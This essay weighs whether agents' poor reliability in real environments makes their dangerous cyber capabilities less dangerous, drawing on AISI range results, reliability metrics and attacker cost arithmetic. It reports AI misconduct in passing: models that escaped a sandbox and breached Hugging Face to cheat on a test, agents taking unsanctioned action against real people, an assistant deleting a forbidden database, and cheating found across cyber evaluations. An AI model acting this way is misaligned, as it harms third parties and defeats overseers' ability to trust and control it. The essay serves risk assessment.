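# Whether Poor Field Reliability Makes Dangerous AI Agent Capabilities Less Dangerous

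## What dangerous-capability tests measure and what "field reliability" means

Before releasing a powerful AI model, developers and some government laboratories run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could carry out or help with a seriously harmful task, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. These evaluations increasingly test agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or web browser to act over many steps with little or no human direction. Agents often do worse in messy real environments than in tests, so anyone who judges risk from test results has to decide whether this gap makes an agent's dangerous capabilities less dangerous, and whether to lower the test score because of it.

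In an April 2026 evaluation, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

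A failure rate of seven in ten is less reassuring when an attacker can also run ten attempts. The test also does not establish how often the model would succeed on a real network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once somebody had given it access. The testers could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

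The testers have since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into this better-secured network in every run that finished, although nobody had planted a weak route for them to find. The failures inside the simulation that made the April result reassuring did not recur with these models, but the simulation still differed from real networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, that it was smaller than most corporate networks, and that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. An assessor who wants to discount this result has to rely on what real networks contain that the simulation lacked.

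### What a score is a score of

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent must complete a multi-step attack. Experts at the AI Security Institute build such ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities. In the earlier ranges, the attack begins after the intruder has gained access. Other evaluations test one skill at a time or ask for written answers about laboratory work.

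Completing an impressive task does not by itself make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder towards it made up of the actor's money, skill, equipment and access. A state already has most of its ladder, while a novice has almost none. A model can extend the ladder by explaining uranium enrichment or writing propaganda, but it cannot supply centrifuges or an audience that trusts the source. On this account, a good evaluation identifies the actor, the bottleneck the model removes, and the human and physical constraints that remain. Many evaluations report only a success rate.

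The success rate itself depends on testers' choices, including how much effort they put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated runs. Testers usually want to measure that best performance because a determined attacker would look for it too, which is also why the British institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards on Zero Energy. They do not always reach it. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one set of comparisons in which testers capped each task at 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) so that they could compare models over time. They acknowledge that the cap understates what the models can do.

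Assessors also choose whether to count success by attempt, which is one try at a task, or by campaign, which is all the tries an actor makes toward one goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 59% on one suite of attack scenarios and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. The average describes a single attempt, while the "at least once" count comes closer to describing a campaign. An assessor who quotes only one of these figures is making a judgment about how much failure matters, perhaps without noticing.

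Applying a test score to the field requires a further assumption. The British testers interpret one result to mean that, with that token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in the test suite. The transfer assumption, which statisticians also call the transport assumption, is the belief that tasks in the field do resemble those in the test, or at least that the field is no easier, so that the score sets an upper limit.

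### From a test score to a release decision

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated rules in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, staff start with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. From the threat model, staff derive capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. They then run evaluations and judge whether the model has reached a threshold.

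OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports that result from this process. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

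Cybersecurity has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". One way to reach Critical is to be able to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute later said its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

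Some details of these rules may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The judgements also matter outside the company because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links its risk assessments to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act.

The thresholds concern hardened real-world targets, but much of the evidence comes from simulations, so an assessor has to infer real-world performance from simulated results. Field reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds in real conditions, as opposed to test conditions. Friction is anything in a real environment that makes an agent fail where it would succeed in a test, such as odd configurations, missing information, defences, people who refuse, or physical handling. A discount is a reduction that an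 assessor makes to a test score, or to the risk inferred from it, to account for friction.

An assessor can discount a test result in several ways. They can lower the score, or keep the score but decide that the model has not reached the threshold because the simulated target was easier than a real one. They can also accept that the model has crossed the threshold but lower their estimate of the remaining risk. Outsiders can probably spot an adjusted score more easily than an optimistic statement about remaining risk.

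Tests can also understate how dangerous a model would be in deployment. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. According to Thesis9, the British testers want readers to treat the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Some practitioners doubt that current tests can settle the question at all. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven security testing, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits what the British testers say about their own ranges.

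### What "unreliable" can mean

People who call agents unreliable may mean that they have a low average success rate, perform inconsistently across identical runs, or fail when conditions change. An agent can have one of these problems without the others, and the differences matter a good deal for risk.

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task. An agent that scores 30% on ten tasks might solve three of them every time and the other seven never, or it might solve each one about three times in ten. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper on ordinary tasks such as web research and customer service, uses a measure that separates these two cases. The measure takes the share of successes p over several runs of each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over tasks. A task that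 the agent always or never solves gets 1, and a task that it solves half the time gets 0. The agent that always solves the same three tasks therefore scores 1 for consistency, while the agent that solves every task three times in ten scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

An attacker may be better off with the less consistent agent. A consistent agent will keep failing against the kind of target it never solves, while an erratic one will eventually get into almost any target if nobody stops it trying. Consistency scores can also fall as an agent improves. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but its consistency on that task alone, by the same formula, fell from 0.16 to 0.04. The more dangerous version therefore scores as less reliable, though luck may explain part of the change because ten runs is a small number.

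Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" to mean an agent's ability to keep succeeding when conditions change. They measure it by changing something that should not matter, such as renaming data fields, making tools time out, or rephrasing the instructions. They then divide the agent's success rate after the change by its rate before, capping the ratio at 1. An agent could succeed in twelve identical runs out of twelve and still fail when the thirteenth network has an unfamiliar layout, so perfect consistency in a test does not prove robustness. Of the three meanings, robustness is closest to friction, but friction is broader. Rabanser and colleagues considered only natural variation and accidental faults. A security team that notices an intruder and cuts off its access is a harsher change of conditions than a renamed field.

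### How the harm comes about

The harm discussed so far is a person using an agent to attack somebody. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and within malfunctions they distinguish loss of control from reliability problems. For agents, this suggests three ways harm can happen: a person misuses the agent, the agent does harm that nobody asked for through loss of control, or the agent makes a mistake.

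When an attacker misuses an agent, the agent's failures hinder the attacker. If practical obstacles defeat the agent, the victim is better off, so poor reliability can justify a lower estimate of the danger, at least in principle. How much lower depends on what the attacker can do about the failures.

Harm that nobody asked for has become a concrete possibility. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in the same month, the British testers found that some of their own agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents in these incidents were unreliable at staying within bounds but quite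 capable of getting through other people's defences. Friction in the outside world can make those defences harder to get through, but it cannot keep agents within bounds. Neither incident depended on a release decision, and the protections in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly begin at the research stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

An agent can cause harm by accident, without malice or dangerous skill. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. They also remark that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unattended. Poor field reliability is the source of this risk, so frequent failures should raise an assessor's estimate of it rather than lower it.

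An agent's test scores might therefore overstate the risk of misuse, overstate the risk of unrequested harm by less or not at all, and understate the risk of blunders. A single reliability figure for all three will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Where the views part

One view is that friction in real environments makes agents fail often enough that test scores overstate the danger. A second is that retries, human supervision and persistence make up for those failures. A third is that unreliable agents are themselves dangerous, so poor field reliability is a reason for more caution. People who hold these views can agree on every test score and still disagree about four things.

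- What does a failure cost, and who pays? GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost about $168, Constantin reports. If a failed run costs an attacker a similar sum and nobody notices it, failure is cheap. When an agent has permission to change its owner's records, the owner pays for the failure.
- Does effort buy success? More attempts and more computing power help an erratic agent. They may do nothing for one that meets the same obstacle every time.
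- What do people repair? A skilled operator who steps in at the point where the agent gets stuck may rescue most of its failures, whereas a novice may not even recognise that it is stuck.
- What do defences do? Detection, a defender's discovery of an attempt, may end the whole campaign. Or it may end one attempt and leave the attacker with saved progress, steps already completed that survive the failure. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at the American policy institute describe one model that made use of the progress a different model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. They warn that agents may exploit incompletely repaired systems in the same way, and they want evaluations to include active defenders.

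## The case that friction in real environments lowers the risk

People who think test scores overstate the danger usually begin with the number of steps an attack requires. Breaking into a company's network and stealing something valuable takes dozens of actions in the right order, and making a weapon takes many more. An agent that sometimes errs at each stage will seldom finish. It will err more often in a real network or laboratory than in a test, because real ones contain obstacles that no tester thought to include. Each failure also delays the attacker and may alert the victim. If all of this holds, an agent poses less risk in the real world than its scores imply.

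### How small errors compound

If an agent must complete n independent steps, succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all of them with probability pⁿ. The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, has 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would take over that network 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would do so only 3% of the time. To take it over half the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 97.9% per step.

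The friction view depends on small drops in p, the per-step success rate, compounding over a long task. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps in a test finishes a 32-step task 52% of the time. If odd configurations and missing information lower that rate to 95% in the field, it finishes 19% of the time. A drop of three percentage points would be hard to notice on a single step, but over 32 steps it removes almost two thirds of the successes.

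Because errors compound over a long task, a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly raise the overall success rate. If every step were equally hard, Claude Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones would correspond to a rise from 96.3% to 98.4% per step, so an improvement of about two points would have doubled the success rate. A reduction in risk that depends on compounding errors can therefore disappear between one version of a model and the next.

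The steps are probably not equally hard, though. Mythos Preview's first ten attempts averaged 22 steps. Three of them were complete, so the seven failures averaged about 18. If every step had been equally hard, the failures would have averaged about 12. Ten attempts are weak evidence, but the pattern fits a network with a few hard steps and many easy ones. On such a network, the number of steps is a poor guide to the danger, and assessors would learn more by asking whether the agent can get past the hard steps.

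One objection is that the formula assumes the agent cannot retry a step. If the agent could try each step twice with independent chances, its success rate would rise from 90% to 99% per step, and from 3% to 72% for the whole chain. Defenders of the friction view can answer that success rates for whole tasks already include retries, since an agent in a test can usually back up and try again before its run ends. They can also point out that some steps allow only one try, because a mistake may crash the service the agent needs or set off an alarm. Neither answer covers an attacker who repeats the whole attempt, which requires a separate calculation.

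### Toby Ord's half-life

Most arguments about task length draw on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers give agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and compare the results with the time skilled people need for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months, and that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

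*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes that a constant chance of failure per minute of work, measured in the time a person would need, could explain these results. Under this model, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with half-life h has a 2^(−t/h) chance of completing a task of length t. With a one-hour half-life, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 0.4% of eight-hour tasks.

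This is the chain calculation with time in place of steps, so the result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute ones. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15 minutes, which Ord thought close enough given the noise in the data.

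Ord took the fit of the constant failure rate model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, far more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord acknowledged that this might be an artefact of averaging people of different ability, and warned that nobody knew whether the model held outside METR's tasks.

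Time horizons have since grown a great deal. METR's previous set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

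The half-life model itself has not held up so well. Ord withdrew its assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The new curve, a Weibull distribution, has an extra parameter k, and the failure rate is constant when k is 1 but falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which means that agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

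The difference is large for the long projects the friction argument is about. The table applies both curves to an agent with a one-hour horizon, roughly the best available in early 2025, and to one with a 40-hour horizon. This assumes that the "working week" is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, like METR's usual headline numbers.

| Human time the task takes | 1-hour horizon, constant failure rate | 1-hour horizon, falling rate (k = 0.6) | 40-hour horizon, constant failure rate | 40-hour horizon, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
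|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 87% | 77% |
| 20 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 71% | 63% |
| 500 hours | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.02% | 4% |

The 20-hour row matches the length of The Last Ones. In early 2025 an assessor could have used either curve to argue that an attack of that length was very unlikely to succeed. Neither curve supports that argument now. The argument still holds only for projects that take months, and there the two curves differ by a factor of more than 200. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would cover even a 500-hour project in about 13 months.

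It also isn't settled that failure rates fall within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of the tasks, and with every eight hours on the other half. The agent completes 58% of the one-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete about 1% of the eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

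Repeated runs help to separate these explanations. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks of a given length. Two runs will both succeed on 50% of tasks if the agent always solves the same half, but on only 25% if every task is a coin toss. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and, for five leading models in the older release, found evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task. If anything, the rate may rise, as it would if errors accumulated. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and Zhao's method relies on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

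METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore does not lower the chance of success equally on every task, so friction fully protects some targets and does not protect others at all.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives the compounding argument firmer support because it varied the length of the same kind of task. Across 10,664 agent runs, success fell by a roughly constant proportion as tasks grew longer. The decline was steepest in a code-like task where one early wrong edit spoiled everything after it. It was much gentler in other tasks, and task structure mattered almost as much as model ability. An attack or a laboratory procedure could resemble either kind of task, so anyone who discounts the risk because of compounding should show that early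 mistakes in that particular project ruin later steps.

### What real environments add

Long chains of steps would cause agents to fail in tests too, so the friction view also needs the claim that real conditions are harder. Some of the best evidence for that claim, and against reading too much into METR's test results, comes from METR itself. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and saw agents struggling when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given. An intruder in an unfamiliar network often faces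 both difficulties.

Newer figures also suggest that agents perform worse in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform in the companies' own research. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The benchmark-based horizons are themselves extrapolated from an index of scores, but a factor of 33 is too large to attribute to noise.

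How long such a gap protects anyone depends on whether it stays the same size. If real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, friction would do more than delay the risk and would remain an obstacle.

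Hacking may not suffer from the same gap as research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning, a training method that works best where a computer can check the answer. Models remain weak where success is a matter of judgment. In METR's update, for example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Choosing a research direction also takes judgment, but a computer can check many steps of a network intrusion, such as whether a password works. A discount based on office or research work would therefore fit some dangerous projects, such as planning a novel weapon, better than it would fit an attack on a badly defended company.

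The International AI Safety Report offers more direct evidence about cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved no challenges in a professional one. They add that results from tests in which a model reads a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. In long attack sequences, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and could not recover from simple errors without human help. For these reasons, the report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. It also said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, but a fully automated attack has since been reported. The conclusion applied to the agents of that time, and the report lists ways in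 which tests can overstate or understate the danger. A test may understate it, for instance, by counting a run as a failure when a human could easily have fixed the problem.

When agents lose track and run irrelevant commands on a monitored network, each stray command also gives defenders something to notice, and an attacker they notice may lose the access needed for the next attempt. This is the friction view's best answer to the objection about retries, but it has been measured the least. No security team was watching The Last Ones or Zero Energy, so agents that failed there lost only time and computing power.

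### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

Friction would matter less if agents were quickly becoming dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this was happening. Their February 2026 draft covers 14 models, and the published version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

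The team ran every task five times under identical conditions, then again with changes that test robustness, such as making tools fail at random with 20% probability. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. They then computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does). Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their success on tasks they could solve.

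The study is weaker support for discounting the risk than its headline suggests. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, the parts of the experiment closest to friction in a real network. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, but an attacker can try another wording. The researchers also designed their metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them, which is why Mythos Preview's consistency on The Last Ones could fall while its success rate rose. The newest models in the published version are from the generation before GPT-6 Astra.

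In *New Paper*, a post that accompanied the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set out how they might be wrong. Very high accuracy might make reliability irrelevant, and a straight-line projection of their trend would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They also think that unattended, high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they don't believe that agents built on language models are on course for that. That standard is right for a company that would have to answer for every failure, but a burglar doesn't need to meet it.

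### From a capability to its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a broader argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in what models can do from the slower work of building products on them, and from the changes that people and organisations must make before those products have much effect. Reliability belongs to the middle stage. In the post with Rabanser, they use this framework to explain why agents that excel on benchmarks have changed the economy only gradually. Applied to dangerous capabilities, it would mean that a high test score is evidence about only the first stage, and that most of the steps leading to actual harm come later.

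The comparison with ordinary business is imperfect because customers, insurers, regulators and cautious managers slow down a company that wants to use agents, but most of them do not hinder a criminal. The practical part of the framework still applies to criminals, since somebody has to turn a capable model into a working tool, pick targets and make money from the result.

In an early 2025 position paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a benchmark identifies a hazard but gives only partial information about how often attackers will use the capability, and almost none about how much damage they would do. They say attackers adopt a technique if it lowers costs, allows more attacks at once, needs little skill or helps them avoid defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible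 and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write convincing emails cheaply. An industry group that tracks phishing saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck. They acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures, which end in 2024.

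Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot during an intrusion and gave them to three leading models of the time. The models agreed to help with at least 90% and answered correctly between 33% and 55% of the time. Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had the skills and did not allow attacks on a much larger scale.

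Critics can reply that nobody can predict which capabilities will become threats, so testers should measure them all as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Their moderate rating applied to a chatbot that answers single questions, so it does not carry over to today's agents. They wrote that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would save labour and let attackers scale up, and that the risk would rise considerably if a tool that did this became openly available.

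## The case that persistent attackers cancel the discount

People who reject the discount agree that friction makes agents fail, and often agree about how much. But they argue that an agent that usually fails can still be very dangerous, because a failure rate that would deter any business hardly matters to an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing. A company that uses an agent to process invoices needs it to be right nearly every time, while a criminal who points the same agent at other people's networks may need it to work only once.

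### What a failure costs

Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and c the price of running the agent once. An agent that succeeds with probability p is worth using when pV exceeds (1 − p)L + c, so the break-even success rate is (L + c)/(V + L).

Suppose an agent costs a few cents to run, saves a company $5 on every invoice it processes correctly, and loses it $500 on every one it gets wrong. The company needs a 99% success rate to break even. Now suppose a criminal makes $50,000 from each victim and pays $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. If a failure costs nothing beyond the run, the criminal breaks even at a success rate of about 0.3%, or one run in 300. Apart from the $168, these sums are invented, but if each invoice mistake lost only $50 and each victim yielded only $5,000, the company would still need 91% and the criminal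 about 3%.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a related argument by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. Chismon says that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defenders often have no such signal. They also act on the live systems they are protecting, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause an outage, while an attack that goes wrong may only fail. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

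If Chismon is right, unreliability hurts defenders more than attackers. An assessor who lowers the estimated danger of agents because they fail in the field should also lower their estimated help to defenders, perhaps by more. But the signal of whether an attempt worked is clearest for technical steps. A thief has no equally quick way to find out whether the stolen files are valuable or whether the victim will pay.

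An attacker who fails can also switch tools or models before trying again. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so an older model will sometimes succeed where the newest one fails. An average failure rate describes one try, with one model, at a typical target, but a determined attacker can try many times, use other models and choose other targets. How quickly repeated tries raise the chance of success depends on whether they keep failing for the same reason.

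### Choosing the victim

Repeated attempts don't help against a target that keeps the agent out every time, but most criminals don't need that particular target. If an agent always gets into five of every 100 companies and never gets into the other 95, its average success rate is 5%. A criminal who runs it once against each of 1,000 companies still gets into 50. At $168 a run, that costs $3,360 per victim.

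An average over the targets in a test can mislead, because attackers don't pick victims at random and the choice of target might matter a lot. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges that the company labels Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The labels are evidently a rough guide, since the model did better on Hard than on Medium. Even so, an attacker who can choose will look for targets like the Easy ones, and the overall average will understate that attacker's chances.

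The argument holds only if soft targets are common, and British officials think they are. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, on vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find and exploit at scale. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

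That last detail also limits the argument. The NCSC added that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing that a typical criminal couldn't already get. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, similarly argues from a practitioner's perspective that criminals want easy money, can still get it from flaws that are years old, and won't do extra work unless forced to. Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. But criminals who rely on old flaws have little use for the novel attacks that the hardest evaluations test. An agent mainly offers them speed, scale and lower costs, and a high score on a difficult range measures those poorly.

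### When the score is too low to begin with

Critics of the discount also say that testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, so an assessor may be lowering a capability estimate that is already too low.

The best evidence comes from tests with larger computing budgets. When AISI's researchers raised their usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time went from ones that take a human expert roughly 2 hours to ones that take 14. The researchers also found that agents need more computing power for tasks that take humans longer, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for a full attack. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, twelve times the old cap.

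An attacker could easily afford a larger token budget. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would add around $40. Suppose an assessor halves the capped horizon of 2 hours to account for friction, and so expects the agent to handle one-hour attacks. If friction does halve the horizon but the attacker pays for the larger budget, the agent can handle seven-hour attacks, seven times what the assessor expected.

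Elicitation depends on more than budget. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it also used a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and that a stronger one would raise success rates.

These findings apply more to some kinds of danger than others. Extra computing power helped most where agents could check their own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. On a health-care benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. A capped score is therefore more likely to be too low for hacking than for projects where the agent gets slow or noisy feedback. AISI has also begun to test leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, so the objection is weaker against its newer results.

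Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An assessor has no reason to think this error is the same size as the budget error.

### How quickly a discount goes out of date

Even a correct discount may not stay correct for long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten professional security experts. Its estimate was 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's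 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Suppose friction cuts the length of attack an agent can finish by 90% and then stays constant. Newer models would make up the loss in about 16 months at the pace of progress AISI estimated in February, or about 19 months at the pace Lyptus estimated.

The current pace is uncertain because AISI's suite has too few long tasks. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the old token cap, so the suite can no longer measure how much further such models could go. The estimated pace also depends on the token cap. For models released over roughly the past year, AISI found growth about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

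Zero Energy shows how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date. AISI spent five months building the range, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but both of the Astra models that followed got in on every completed run. The median cost of a success was $429 for the first Astra model and less than half that for the second. Constantin reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

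Doubling times, however, compare successive models, while a release decision concerns one model. An assessor who was reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures was not wrong about that model. The growth figures are strongest as evidence against a fixed rule, such as "halve the score", that assessors apply to one model after another. A single model's field performance can still improve after release as people write better scaffolds and computing gets cheaper, but there is no reason to expect it to double every five months.

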